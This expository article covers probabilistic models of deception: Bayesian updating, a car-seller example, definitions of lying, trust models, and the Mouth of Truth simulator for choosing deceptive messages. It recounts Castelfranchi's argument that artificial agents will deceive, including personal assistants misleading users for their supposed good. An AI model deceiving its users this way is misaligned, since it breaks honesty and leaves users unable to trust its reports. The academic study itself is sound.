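# How a message changes a receiver's beliefs, and how a deceiver exploits the change: probabilistic models

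## Beliefs as probabilities and messages as evidence

Probabilistic models of deception describe how a message changes the beliefs of its receiver, who may be a person or a machine, and how a sender who can foresee the change can choose a message that produces a false belief. Work on the subject comes from philosophy, economics, psychology and artificial intelligence. Most of it relies on Bayes' rule, which goes back to an essay by the British cleric Thomas Bayes, published posthumously in 1764. The rule specifies how much a belief should change in response to new evidence. A receiver can apply it correctly and still end up with a false belief, because the calculation uses an estimate of how the sender behaves, and that estimate may be wrong.

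### Degrees of belief and Bayes' rule

The models represent how strongly a person believes a claim as a number between 0 and 1, whereas in ordinary speech a person either believes it or does not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003), subjectivists about probability hold that beliefs come in grades of strength, and that an ideally rational person's grades obey the laws of probability. These laws set a standard for belief, and how closely people meet it is a separate, empirical question.

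Before the seller says anything, a buyer looking at a used car gives a probability of 0.6 to the claim that the car is sound and 0.4 to the claim that it is faulty. The 0.6 is the prior, the probability a receiver gives a claim before getting a message. It may come from the car's age, its price or the model's record. The seller then sends the message "sound".

How far the buyer's belief should move depends on how probable the message is if the car is sound and how probable it is if the car is faulty. The buyer thinks that the seller of a sound car would call it sound with probability 1, and that the seller of a faulty car would do so with probability 0.1. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second, here 10, which means the message is ten times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false.

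The calculation is shortest in odds. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so the buyer starts with odds of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5 to 1. Bayes' rule then reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

15 = 1.5 × 10

Odds of 15 to 1 correspond to a probability of 15/16, or 0.9375. This is the posterior, the probability the receiver gives the claim after the message. The message's impact is the difference between the posterior and the prior, 0.3375.

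Counting cars gives the same answer. Of 1,000 cars like this one, the buyer expects 600 to be sound and 400 faulty. The sellers of all 600 sound cars say "sound", and so do the sellers of 40 of the faulty ones. The buyer has met one of these 640 sellers, 600 of whom have a sound car, so the probability that this car is sound is 600/640, or about 0.94.

Evidence of the same strength can leave two people with very different beliefs if their starting probabilities differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of American mortality in 2000, when about 2.4 million of 275 million people died, a rate of 0.00873. People aged 75 or over made up 57 percent of those who died and about 5.6 percent of those who survived the year. Membership in that age group therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 10 for the claim that a randomly chosen American died that year, almost the same ratio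 as the seller's message has for the claim that the car is sound. Learning that the person was 75 or over raises the probability of death only to 0.082, because it started so low.

A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. This is one case of what the same encyclopedia entry calls the weak likelihood principle, under which a piece of data supports a claim if and only if it is more probable when the claim is true than when it is false. A message that someone would send whether or not the claim is true is no evidence about it, however firmly it is worded.

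The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* formulates the rule for replacing priors with posteriors so that it applies to a statement one has become certain of, and that statement must include all of one's new evidence. The buyer has become certain that the seller said "sound". The buyer must still infer whether the car is sound, and that inference depends on the buyer's opinion of the seller. If the seller hesitated, or answered only when pressed, that is also part of the evidence and has its own likelihoods.

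### The rule the buyer assumes and the rule the seller follows

A reporting rule gives the probability that a sender issues each message in each state of the world. The figures 1 and 0.1 describe the rule the buyer assumes, which the seller need not follow. If this seller says "sound" about every car, the message has probability 1 whether the car is sound or faulty. The likelihood ratio is then 1, the odds stay at 1.5 to 1, and the correct posterior is still 0.6. The buyer, who updates on the assumed rule, reaches 0.9375 instead.

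Sellers can also follow less extreme rules between these two. The sellers below all describe every sound car as sound and differ only in how they describe faulty ones.

| Share of faulty cars the seller calls sound | Likelihood ratio of "sound" | Correct posterior | Posterior of a buyer who assumes 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.9375 | 0.9375 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.9375 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.9375 |

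A figure is "correct" here if it matches the share of sound cars among those the seller calls sound. In a single sale, a buyer who happens to get a sound car from the seller in the bottom row is closer to the truth at 0.9375 than at the correct figure, 0.6. But over 1,000 sales by that seller, buyers who believe the 0.9375 figure expect about 62 faulty cars and get 400.

The buyer cannot detect the mistake from the arithmetic. By the buyer's own assumptions, the seller had a 0.64 probability of saying "sound", which would raise the buyer's belief that the car is sound to 0.9375, and a 0.36 probability of saying something else, which would lower it to 0 because only faulty cars get any other description. The average of these two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.6, the prior. The same is true for any receiver who applies Bayes' rule. The expected posterior, calculated with the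 probabilities the receiver assigns to the possible messages, equals the prior. A seller who always says "sound" raises the belief in every conversation, but a buyer who has only one conversation cannot see that the belief never falls.

Medical testing uses the same mathematics without this difficulty. A test's likelihood ratio is its true positive rate divided by its false positive rate, and the assumed seller is equivalent to a test with rates of 1 and 0.1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists, as one attraction of Bayes' rule, that likelihoods are typically easier to establish and less subjective than the probabilities one wants to derive from them. Scientists often design experiments so that everyone can agree on the likelihoods. A laboratory can measure a test's false positive rate in advance and expect it to hold for the next patient, but the seller chooses their own false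 positive rate and has a financial stake in it. When the sender is strategic, the likelihoods, usually the most reliable part of the calculation, become the part most open to manipulation.

### Lies, deception and honest error

If the car is faulty, the buyer whose probability has reached 0.9375 may have dealt with a liar, a deceiver who told no lie, or an honest seller who was mistaken.

Honest error is the simplest case. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), George tells Hillary that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction. The statement is false, but if George does not believe it is false, he is not lying.

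Whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes. The traditional definition, as the same entry gives it, has four conditions: the speaker makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it. The statement can therefore be true. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, Fascist guards question a prisoner, Pablo Ibbieta, about his comrade Ramon Gris. Ibbieta believes Gris is with his cousins but tells the guards that Gris is hiding in the cemetery. Gris is in fact in the cemetery, and the guards arrest him there. Ibbieta lied under this definition, although he deceived nobody about where Gris was.

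Philosophers dispute the fourth condition; *Lying and Deception* notes that several have recently argued that a lie needs no intent to deceive. The definition quoted in *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying* omits this condition and counts as a lie any statement that the speaker believes to be false. This simpler definition is enough for probabilistic models, because they can represent the sender's purpose separately.

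A working definition of deception is deliberately causing a receiver to hold a false or less accurate belief, with or without a lie. Formal definitions differ over how to make this exact. In the standard example of deception by a true statement, John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary answers that Valentino has been sick with mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she had a date with him the night before. If John concludes that she has not seen Valentino, she has deceived him without lying. His inference is reasonable by Bayes' rule, because he assumes that someone who has not seen Valentino is much more likely to give this answer than someone who has. But Mary does not choose her answers the way he assumes. A car seller can deceive a buyer in the same way by saying "it passed its inspection in March" when the gearbox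 failed in May.

The buyer's 0.1 could describe a dishonest seller who lies about one faulty car in ten or an honest seller who overlooks one fault in ten, and the posterior is 0.9375 in both cases. But a larger profit would give the dishonest seller a reason to lie more often, while it wouldn't directly affect how many faults the honest seller misses.

### The sincerity assumption

Early computer models of conversation mostly left out lies. Their designers drew on speech act theory, in which the philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle treated utterances as actions that must meet certain conditions to be performed properly. One condition for an assertion is that the speaker believes it. Paul Grice's maxims for cooperative conversation include a similar rule against saying what one believes to be false or lacks evidence for.

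Galliers (1989), in *A theoretical framework for computer models of cooperative dialogue, acknowledging multi-agent conflict*, traces how these ideas entered programs. Around 1980 James Allen and Raymond Perrault built a system that answered questions about train times. If a traveller asked when the Montreal train leaves, the system could infer that they probably wanted to board or meet the train, and give the gate as well. It represented informing someone as a step in a plan, with the precondition that the speaker knows the proposition and the effect that the hearer knows it. This is a sensible simplification for giving train information, but a planner restricted to this step cannot lie, because the step is available only when the proposition is true.

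Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque later defined sincerity explicitly. A speaker is sincere with a hearer about a proposition if, whenever the speaker chooses to make the hearer believe it, the speaker chooses to make the hearer *know* it. Their helpful agents adopted whatever goals others communicated, unless those goals conflicted with their own or the speaker seemed insincere. Galliers objected that most research of the time equated cooperation with benevolence, so that conflicts never arose or the agents avoided them. She treated truthfulness as a property of single utterances, measured against the speaker's belief, so an agent can be truthful in one sentence and untruthful in the next. In her account, hearers decide for themselves whether to adopt a belief.

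She tried the framework on a trade union negotiation and on a scene from *Othello*. In her analysis, Iago thinks that Othello's belief in Iago's honesty is stronger than his belief in Desdemona's love. Once Iago suggests that Desdemona is unfaithful, Othello cannot keep both beliefs, and he gives up the weaker one. Her logic represents this as a preference between beliefs, without degrees of probability, so it cannot represent how much stronger Othello's belief in Iago's honesty has to be.

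The assumption also entered technical standards. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a body that wrote specifications for communication between software agents, defined a message type called "confirm". Under the definition in FIPA (2000), the sender believes a proposition, intends the receiver to believe it too, and believes that the receiver is uncertain about it. The receiver may conclude that the sender believes the proposition, but whether the receiver comes to believe it too depends on its trust in the sender's sincerity and reliability.

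Sincerity is the assumption that, under the reporting rule, a sender has zero probability of asserting something he or she believes to be false. False messages can then come only from error. If a sincere seller also never missed a fault, the likelihood ratio would be infinite, and a single message from that seller would move the buyer from 0.6 to certainty.

Assuming that speakers are sincere causes problems when the parties' interests diverge. Arcol, an agent language, requires its users to be sincere and lets them presume that others are too. In *A Formal Account of Dishonesty*, Sakama, Caminada and Herzig (2014) repeat the criticism that this makes Arcol unusable for electronic commerce or any kind of negotiation. Isaac and Bridewell (2013) found that most work on inferring mental states from dialogue still assumed that speakers were cooperative and truthful.

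### Castelfranchi's case for expecting deceptive machines

In *Artificial liars: Why Computers Will (Necessarily) Deceive Us and Each Other* (2000), the Italian cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi argued that the assumption would fail for artificial agents. He expected some agents to deceive maliciously, to commit fraud, harm competitors or steal information for their owners. He also claimed that people would want deceptive agents for good reasons.

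His firmest example is database security. To protect confidential records from unauthorized users, designers already had a method, "multi-level security", that uses deliberately wrong answers and cover stories. Bayes' rule explains why simply refusing to answer may not be enough. If the system refuses only when a secret record exists, a refusal proves that the record exists. A false but ordinary answer reveals nothing as long as the user cannot tell it from a true one.

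Other cases come from advice. A doctor may say little about a drug's side effects to avoid discouraging the patient, and a public health message may omit that a contraceptive sometimes fails. Castelfranchi expected software to give much of this advice before long, and he asked whether it would be paternalistic in the same way. A personal assistant might likewise mislead its user to protect the user's interests against short-term preferences. Most of this deception can be done by omission, without lying. It is harder to judge whether it is benign than in the database case, because it is supposed to be justified by the interests of the person deceived.

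Castelfranchi's bargaining example is weaker. He argues that an agent bidding in an online auction should not offer an item's full value if it could get the item for less, and he counts this as deception. But a low bid misleads only a seller who assumes it states what the item is worth to the bidder. If everyone knows that bidders hold back, the rule the seller assumes matches the one bidders follow, and the bid need not create a false belief.

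Castelfranchi argued from the tasks that people would give to agents and reported no experiment, so his examples support "will" better than "necessarily". They do weaken the idea that honest designers would produce only honest machines. He also asked what safeguards could protect people and their agents, and which protocols could reduce the incentive to lie. Humans could also deceive agents. In *The Role of Trust and Deception in Virtual Societies*, Castelfranchi and Tan (2002) argued that artificial agents must be able to reason about the trustworthiness and deceptive actions of the humans they deal with. A year later, in *Can Computers Deliberately Deceive?*, De Rosis, Carofiglio and colleagues, including Castelfranchi (2003), challenged the sincerity assumption in a probabilistic model of a message's effect on the receiver's mind.

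## How a receiver updates on a message from a source that may be lying

The buyer in the car example assumed that the seller of a faulty car would call it sound with probability 0.1. That figure can come from the buyer's opinion of sellers. Suppose the buyer thinks there are two kinds. An honest seller knows the car's condition and reports it truthfully, while a dishonest seller calls every car sound. The buyer's trust, the probability that this seller reports honestly, is 0.9. If the car is faulty, only a dishonest seller calls it sound, so the probability of the message is 0.1. If the car is sound, both kinds say so, and the probability is 1.

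### Updating on the car and the seller together

The message is evidence about the seller as well as the car, so the buyer should revise both beliefs at once. There are four combinations of car and seller. If the buyer initially treats the car's condition and the seller's honesty as independent, the probability of each combination is a product, such as 0.6 × 0.9 for a sound car and an honest seller. The buyer multiplies each product by the probability that the seller would say "sound" in that case, then divides by the sum of the four results, 0.64.

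| Car and seller | Before the message | Probability of "sound" | After the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, honest | 0.54 | 1 | 0.84375 |
| Faulty, honest | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |
| Sound, dishonest | 0.06 | 1 | 0.09375 |
| Faulty, dishonest | 0.04 | 1 | 0.0625 |

The two rows with a sound car add up to 0.9375, the same posterior as before. The two rows with an honest seller add up to 0.84, so trust has fallen from 0.9. The message made the buyer more confident that the car is sound but slightly more suspicious of the seller. Trust fell because a dishonest seller was certain to say "sound", whereas an honest seller would say it only if the car was sound, which had a probability of 0.6.

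The message also makes the buyer's beliefs about the car and the seller depend on each other. Before the message, learning about the seller would not have changed the buyer's belief about the car. Suppose a friend now tells the buyer that this seller is dishonest. Only the bottom two rows remain, and the probability that the car is sound drops back to 0.6. If instead a mechanic finds a fault, trust falls to 0, and if the mechanic finds the car sound, trust returns to 0.9. To make these corrections later, the buyer has to remember the whole table, not just the two totals, 0.9375 and 0.84.

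Using the table also keeps the buyer from counting a repeated message as new evidence. If the seller says "sound" a second time, the buyer's odds should stay at 15 to 1, because the message is certain under every combination that is still possible. Applying the likelihood ratio of 10 again would wrongly raise the odds to 150 to 1.

### Why an implausible claim damages its source

Suppose the buyer has learned that the car stood in a flood and gives it only a 0.05 chance of being sound. The buyer's trust again starts at 0.9, and the seller says "sound". In 1,000 such sales, 50 cars are sound. Of the 900 honest sellers, only the 45 with a sound car call it sound, while all 100 dishonest sellers do so whatever the car's condition. Of the 145 sellers who say "sound", 50 have a sound car and 45 are honest. The probability that the car is sound therefore rises from 0.05 to 0.34, and trust falls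 from 0.9 to 0.31.

The likelihood ratio for the car is still 10, so the message is as strong evidence about the car as it was before the flood. But a dishonest seller is now a more likely explanation for the message than a sound car. This hurts the 45 honest sellers as much as the dishonest ones, because sound cars are now unlikely and the buyer cannot tell which sellers are telling the truth.

How much trust a receiver loses in a source after hearing a claim depends on what an unreliable source would have said. The table below compares the dishonest seller, who always says "sound", with a seller who knows nothing about cars and says "sound" or "faulty" at random. In both cases the buyer starts with a trust of 0.9 and hears "sound".

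| Prior that the car is sound | Trust afterwards, if the alternative is a liar | Trust afterwards, if the alternative is a guesser |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| 0.3 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.47 |

If an unreliable seller guesses at random, a claim raises the receiver's trust when its prior probability is above 0.5, because a reliable seller is then more likely than a guesser to make it. If an unreliable seller instead always says "sound", hearing "sound" cannot raise trust, however plausible it is. Only "faulty" can, and it raises trust to 1 because the liar never says it.

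Da Costa Pereira, Tettamanzi and Villata (2015), in *A Computational Model of Trust Based on Message Content and Source*, point out that a claim which fits what a person already believes may leave those beliefs unchanged and still increase trust in the source. Trust should increase in this way if the source is a guesser, but not if it is this liar. Their model partly guards against the problem by also comparing the source's goals with the receiver's. It sets overall trust to the lower of two scores, one for how well the source's arguments have held up and one for its goals and character, so a source with hostile goals cannot gain much trust by saying what the receiver already believes. The model uses possibility theory, an alternative to probability, and keeps trust and distrust as separate numbers that are both zero when the receiver knows nothing about the source. A single probability of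 0.5 cannot distinguish that ignorance from a long record of mixed results.

Psychologists have studied how people use the content of a message to judge its source (e.g. Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018, *The bi-directional relationship between source characteristics and message content*). A sender who knows that people do this can make plausible claims first and lie later.

### Competence and sincerity

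So far a false "sound" could only come from a liar. Real sellers also make mistakes, and the buyer should respond differently to a mistake than to a lie. Paglieri, Castelfranchi and colleagues (2014), in *Trusting the messenger because of the message*, split trust in a source into trust in its sincerity and in its competence in a particular domain. When the receiver finds out how good the information was, they revise their trust in the source and have to divide the credit or blame between sincerity and competence. In this framework, how much they revise their trust and how they divide the credit or blame also depend on how uncertainty is reduced and on social comparison.

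The car example shows how such a division works. Suppose each seller is either skilled and notices every fault, or unskilled and misses half of them. The buyer believes that 90% of sellers are sincere and 80% are skilled, and that the two traits are independent. The seller says "sound", and a week later the gearbox fails because of a fault that was already there at the time of sale.

An insincere seller would certainly have called this faulty car sound, which contributes 0.1 to the probability of the false report. A sincere but unskilled seller would have done so half the time, which contributes 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.09. A sincere and skilled seller would never have done so. The probability that the seller is sincere falls from 0.9 to 0.09/0.19, or 0.47, and the probability that the seller is skilled falls from 0.8 to 0.42. If the buyer had ruled out honest mistakes, the same report would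 have reduced the probability of sincerity to 0.

Incompetence cannot explain some false claims. If the seller said "I have owned this car since it was new" and the papers show three earlier owners, the seller almost certainly lied, and the buyer has learned nothing about the seller's skill with gearboxes. A mistake that costs the seller money is evidence of sincerity. If unskilled sellers sometimes report faults that do not exist, a seller who wrongly calls a sound car faulty has shown both incompetence and sincerity, since dishonest sellers in this model never do that.

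How the buyer divides the blame between lack of skill and insincerity determines what he or she should believe next. A sincere seller who knows little about cars is unreliable about the engine but reliable about the car's history, whereas an insincere seller is unreliable about anything that affects the sale, however well he or she knows cars.

### When a message should lower belief in what it says

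Under Bayes' rule, a statement is evidence for its opposite only if the source is more likely to make it when it is false than when it is true. People sometimes treat a statement as evidence for the opposite just because they distrust the source.

Let trust be *t*, and let the honest seller again be fully informed. The dishonest seller now calls a sound car sound with probability *a* and a faulty car sound with probability *b*. The two likelihoods of the message "sound" are:

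if the car is sound: *t* + (1 − *t*)*a*

if the car is faulty: (1 − *t*)*b*

The message lowers the buyer's belief when the second is larger than the first, which rearranges to

*t*/(1 − *t*) < *b* − *a*

Since *b* − *a* cannot exceed 1, this requires trust below 0.5. It also requires *b* to be larger than *a*, so low trust alone is not enough. The seller who says "sound" about every car has *a* = *b* = 1, so that seller's "sound" is never evidence of a fault, however little the receiver trusts the seller.

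Suppose instead that the dealer keeps the good cars for friends and praises the bad ones to strangers. To strangers, this dealer calls only 20% of the sound cars sound, but all of the faulty ones. If the buyer's trust is 0.3, the message "sound" has probability 0.44 if the car is sound and 0.7 if it is faulty. Hearing it then lowers the buyer's belief that the car is sound from 0.6 to 0.49. This update is justified only if the buyer knows a good deal about the dealer's habits. Someone who believes the opposite of whatever a distrusted source says, without asking how the source picks its statements, can be as wrong as someone who believes everything it says.

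### Distrust as a mixture of two reporting rules

The buyer's calculation starts from an explicit theory about liars. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, start instead from how the receiver ranks bets before and after each message. An observer in their model sees these rankings and knows what reporting rule the receiver has been offered. They ask which patterns in the rankings would reveal that the receiver does not fully trust the rule.

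Noor and Yang's answer depends on a property they call Homogeneity. If a message becomes rarer by the same factor in every state of the world, its likelihood ratios stay the same. A receiver who trusts the rule completely should then draw the same conclusion from the message, but one who doubts the rule should not. In their example, a text message asking for money suggests that the sender is in trouble if it comes from a relative, but suggests a scam if it comes from a distant acquaintance, who would hardly ever ask.

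Suppose a relative asks for help with probability 0.5 when in need and 0.05 otherwise, and an acquaintance does so with probabilities 0.01 and 0.001. In both cases, a request is 10 times as likely if the person is in need. If there is also a 0.1 chance that the text comes from a scammer, who always asks, the probabilities for the relative become 0.55 and 0.145, a ratio of 3.8. For the acquaintance they become 0.109 and 0.1009, a ratio of 1.08, so the request is almost no evidence of need.

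Noor and Yang list the other properties of Bayesian updating as axioms. One of them concerns a receiver who does not know which of two rules produced a message. If the receiver would prefer the same bet under either rule, the receiver must also prefer it while uncertain between them. Under another, the relative odds of two states depend only on how probable the message is in those states. A third requires that a message made less informative, by adding the same amount to its probability in every state, pulls beliefs toward the prior. There is also a condition that excludes receivers who never update at all. With Homogeneity included, the axioms hold exactly when the receiver applies Bayes' rule to the offered rule, σ. When Noor and Yang remove Homogeneity and keep the rest, the posterior of each state ω after message *s* is proportional to

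[*t*σ(*s*|ω) + (1 − *t*)ρ(*s*|ω)] × *p*(ω)

Here *p*(ω) is the prior and ρ is an alternative reporting rule the receiver has in mind. The receiver applies Bayes' rule to a mixture of the offered rule and ρ, with trust *t* as the weight on the offered rule. If at least one offered rule leaves the receiver's beliefs unchanged, an observer can work out *t* from the receiver's choices, and also ρ if trust is incomplete.

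In one of their examples, a truthful sender follows σ, while a strategic sender announces σ but sends the favourable message regardless of the facts. This is the same setup as the car seller example. If σ is perfect honesty, the mixture gives the favourable message a probability of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 1 for a sound car and 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 for a faulty one. Their formula for trust after the message also gives 0.84. Trust rises only if the receiver's prior makes the message more probable under σ than under ρ, which is the general form of the plausibility effect.

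For a single message, the mixture rule and the joint update are the same calculation. The theorem shows that anyone who obeys the remaining axioms must behave *as if* they were doing this calculation, however they actually reason. It also gives a test for telling distrust from biased updating. Noor and Yang find that well-known models of biased updating all satisfy Homogeneity, so a receiver who violates it may be distrustful rather than irrational.

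The observer cannot always tell whether the receiver doubts a source's competence or its sincerity. Noor and Yang also consider a receiver who fears that a flaw in the process garbles the messages. The buyer's 0.1 fits honest mistakes as well as lies, and both give the same *t* and ρ. The observer can therefore use the theorem to recover only how much the receiver discounts the source.

Distrusting an honest source can make a receiver's beliefs too low on average. If honest sellers offer 1,000 cars, 600 of them sound, the wary buyers assign a probability of 0.9375 of being sound to each of the 600 cars they hear are sound and 0 to the other 400. Their beliefs average 0.5625, although 0.6 of the cars are sound. Noor and Yang prove that the direction of such errors depends on how σ compares with ρ, while trust affects only their size.

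The error can also favour whatever the receiver already believes. Suppose a newspaper is right 90 percent of the time, but a reader thinks there is an even chance that it decides what to report by tossing a coin. Suppose also that 80 percent of the claims to which the reader gives a probability of 0.8 are true. After the newspaper has reported on these claims, the reader's probability for them averages 0.83. Claims that start at 0.2 end at an average of 0.17. The reader takes a report that contradicts a strong belief as a sign that the newspaper is tossing a coin, and so discounts it. The result resembles confirmation bias, even though the reader has no motive to protect a belief.

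The formula can be used in cases the theorem doesn't cover. Noor and Yang need at least four states of the world to derive the mixture from the axioms, though one can apply the formula with two. They study beliefs after one message, while a buyer may hear several from the same seller. More seriously, *t* and ρ must stay fixed as the offered rule changes. A strategic sender breaks this condition if a new rule reverses the meaning of the messages, because the sender will then switch to the other message. The trust *t* may also depend on σ, because a seller who claims never to have missed a fault may deserve less trust than one who admits to missing a few.

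### Weighing a statement and storing a simpler belief

The joint update requires the receiver to keep track of every combination of claims and sources. This is easy with one car and one seller, but when many people make claims about one another, there are too many combinations for any realistic memory to hold. The simulated agents in Enßlin, Kainz and Bœhm's *A Reputation Game Simulation* (2022) do the joint calculation for each message and then store only part of the result.

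The agents talk in pairs about the honesty of some agent, who may be one of the two. Each agent's belief about another consists of two counts, one of honest statements and one of lies. These counts define a beta distribution, a curve that shows the probability of each level of honesty from 0 to 1. With *m* honest statements and *l* lies, the average of the curve is (*m* + 1)/(*m* + *l* + 2), which Enßlin and colleagues call the agent's reputation. The curve is flat when both counts are 0 and narrows as they grow, so an agent that knows nothing about another has a different belief from one that has seen 50 honest statements and 50 lies, although both curves average 0.5.

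When a message arrives, the receiver first estimates the probability that it is honest. In odds form the rule is:

odds that the message is honest = odds from the speaker's reputation ÷ *R*

*R* is how many times more probable the message's features are if it is a lie than if it is honest. The receiver thinks the message is equally likely to be honest or a lie when *R* is 9 for a speaker with a reputation of 0.9, and when *R* is 1/9 for a speaker with a reputation of 0.1. *R* can therefore be 81 times higher for the trusted speaker before the receiver thinks the message is more likely to be a lie.

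Different agents use different clues to set *R*. Most liars blush in 10 percent of their lies, and a blush reveals the lie with certainty. An agent that describes itself as less honest than the receiver thought must be telling the truth, because liars in the game do not understate their own honesty. More critical agents also measure surprise, which is how much accepting the message would change their belief, relative to recent surprises. They then set *R* in proportion to the square of the surprise.

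This also produces a plausibility effect in the game, but with weaker justification than in the car example, where the effect followed from what honest and dishonest sellers would say. Enßlin and colleagues chose the formula for surprise ad hoc. Oddly, a message that exactly matches the receiver's belief has a surprise of 0, so *R* is 0 and the critical agent treats the message as certainly honest unless the speaker blushes. The joint update would not treat a message as certainly honest if it came from a seller who says "sound" about everything.

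The receiver then combines two possible updates. If the message is honest, the receiver adds one honest statement to the speaker's record and the message's new information to the topic's record. If it is a lie, the receiver adds one lie to the speaker's record and leaves the topic's record alone. The correct posterior is the average of the two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The car buyer could calculate the same way. With probability 0.84375 the seller is honest and the car is certainly sound, and with probability 0.15625 the seller is dishonest and the probability that the car is sound stays at 0.6. The weighted average is again 0.9375. Enßlin and colleagues left out the possibility that a speaker is honestly misinformed, so agents in the game always interpret a false message as a lie, and their trust in a speaker concerns only sincerity.

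The agent departs from the joint update only when it stores the result. It replaces the correct posterior with one beta distribution for the speaker and another for the topic. This unavoidably loses some information, and the agent chooses the two distributions to minimize that loss, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

A receiver that stores its belief as a beta distribution can lose the shape of a divided opinion. In an example from the simulation, the receiver has counted 1 honest statement and 23 lies from a speaker, who now claims a record of 23 honest statements and 1 lie. If the receiver thinks the claim is as likely to be honest as not, the correct posterior has two peaks, one for a speaker who nearly always lies and one for a speaker who is honest about half the time. A beta distribution with these counts cannot have two such peaks, so the receiver stores 0 honest statements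 and 1.5 lies. This gives an average honesty of about 0.29, close to the correct one, but shrinks the evidence from 24 statements to the equivalent of one or two, and the next message can move the belief much further. Critical agents would rarely get into this position, because they would give such a surprising claim far less credit.

The agents also lose the link between speaker and topic, so when they discover that someone is less honest than they thought, they do not reconsider what that person told them. A car buyer who stored 0.9375 for the car and 0.84 for the seller as separate facts would have no reason to change the first number on hearing that the seller is a liar. It would stay at 0.9375 instead of returning to 0.6.

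Storing the two beliefs separately also leads the buyer to treat repetition as evidence. If the seller says "sound" again, this buyer calculates that a faulty car would produce the message with probability only 0.16, and raises the probability that the car is sound from 0.9375 to 0.99. The agents in the game partly avoid this error by estimating what each speaker believed earlier and counting only the change as new evidence. This works as long as the estimate is right and the information really comes from the speaker. When an agent's own earlier statement comes back to it through someone else, the agent does not recognize it and may count it as new support.

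## The 2003 model of information impact and the choice of a deceptive message

A sender who knows how a receiver updates beliefs can predict what the receiver would believe after each possible message, then choose the message with the most useful result. De Rosis and colleagues built their 2003 paper around this idea. They proposed a "model of information impact on the Receiver's mind" and wrote a simulator, Mouth of Truth, to try out deceptive strategies.

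### Earlier programs from the same group

The group had already built agents whose interests conflict. XANTHIPPE, a program by Fiorella de Rosis and Floriana Grasso, simulated dialogues in which the speakers try to resolve a conflict, using examples from medicine. *Deception and Suspicion in Medical Interactions* (Castelfranchi, de Rosis and Grasso, 1999) reports that the program behaved believably in most of the simpler situations but could not handle reticence, omission or stronger forms of deception.

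Castelfranchi, Falcone and de Rosis (1998), in *Deceiving in GOLEM*, studied agents that deceive to get help. The agents live in a "blocks world", a standard test setting in artificial intelligence, and their goals are to build different structures from the same blocks. They can do this alone or ask others for help. An agent can deceive another about its abilities, goals or personality, for instance by pretending that it cannot move a block so that the other agent will move it. But it cannot lie about requests it has made or plans to make. Dias, Aylett and colleagues (2013), in *The Great Deceivers*, explain that an agent would need to reason about how other agents reason to tell such lies, which GOLEM's agents cannot do.

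Carofiglio and de Rosis (2001) then studied arguments that exploit what the receiver does not know, in *Exploiting Uncertainty and Incomplete Knowledge in Deceptive Argumentation*.

### The sender's network of the receiver's beliefs

In Mouth of Truth, a sender tries to convince a receiver that some fact is not true. As Dias and colleagues describe it, the program uses belief networks, graphs in which each node is a claim and the links carry conditional probabilities. When the probability of one claim changes, the probabilities of the claims linked to it change too. The sender can therefore weaken a belief without mentioning it, for example by saying that the floor outside is dry to make the receiver doubt that it rained.

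As an invented example, suppose the receiver gives rain a probability of 0.9, and thinks the floor would be dry with probability 0.1 if it had rained and 0.9 if it had not. A dry floor then has a likelihood ratio of 1/9 for rain. If the receiver accepts that the floor is dry, the odds of rain fall from 9:1 to 1:1, so the receiver now thinks it is equally likely that it rained or didn't.

A car seller has similar options. Suppose the buyer thinks a sound car has a recent service stamp in its logbook with probability 0.9, and a faulty car has one with probability 0.5. The stamp has a likelihood ratio of 1.8, so seeing it raises the buyer's odds that the car is sound from 1.5 to 2.7, and the probability from 0.6 to 0.73.

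The seller could also make a claim one link further from the fact, that the local garage knows the car well. Suppose the buyer thinks this is true of 95 percent of cars with a stamp and 20 percent of cars without one, whatever their condition. Combined with the figures for the stamp, this means the garage knows the car well with probability 0.875 if the car is sound and 0.575 if it is faulty. The likelihood ratio is only 1.5, and the buyer ends with a probability of 0.70 that the car is sound. Each extra link weakens the effect, so a sender who moves further from the fact to avoid suspicion has less influence on the receiver's belief.

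To predict these changes, the sender needs to know what is in the receiver's network. According to Dias and colleagues, Mouth of Truth simplifies this by having the sender act as if the receiver had the same beliefs and reasoning rules as itself. The sender cannot attribute all of its beliefs to the receiver, because a seller who knew of a fault would then assume that the buyer knew of it too. But the seller can copy the links from its own network and assume that the buyer sees the same connection between stamps and sound cars.

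The shortcut fails when the sender and receiver reason differently. A buyer who once worked at a garage that stamped every logbook without looking at the car would give the stamp a probability of 0.9 in both cases. The likelihood ratio would then be 1, and the buyer's belief would stay at 0.6 instead of rising to 0.73 as the seller expected. Later planning models give the sender a separate model of the other agent's mind.

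The sender also needs a way to compare the predicted changes. De Rosis and colleagues do not give their formula for impact in the paper's abstract. If impact is the posterior minus the prior, as in the car example, the message "sound" has its greatest impact on a buyer whose belief rises from 0.24 to 0.76. If the buyer's belief starts at 0.95, it rises by less than 0.05. A sender who can choose which receiver or which belief to target gains little by targeting a belief that is already close to certain.

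### Deception with and without a lie

De Rosis and colleagues treat the lie as a special case of deception and use several criteria to distinguish the other forms. The abstract does not list these criteria, but Castelfranchi had already worked out a general theory of deception with Isabella Poggi. *Facial Deception in Humans and ECAs* (Poggi, Niewiadomski and Pelachaud, 2008) summarizes that theory. One agent deceives another if it wants the other to have a false belief, or to lack a true one, about something relevant to the other's goals. The deceiver must also want to keep this aim hidden, and must do or omit something to achieve it.

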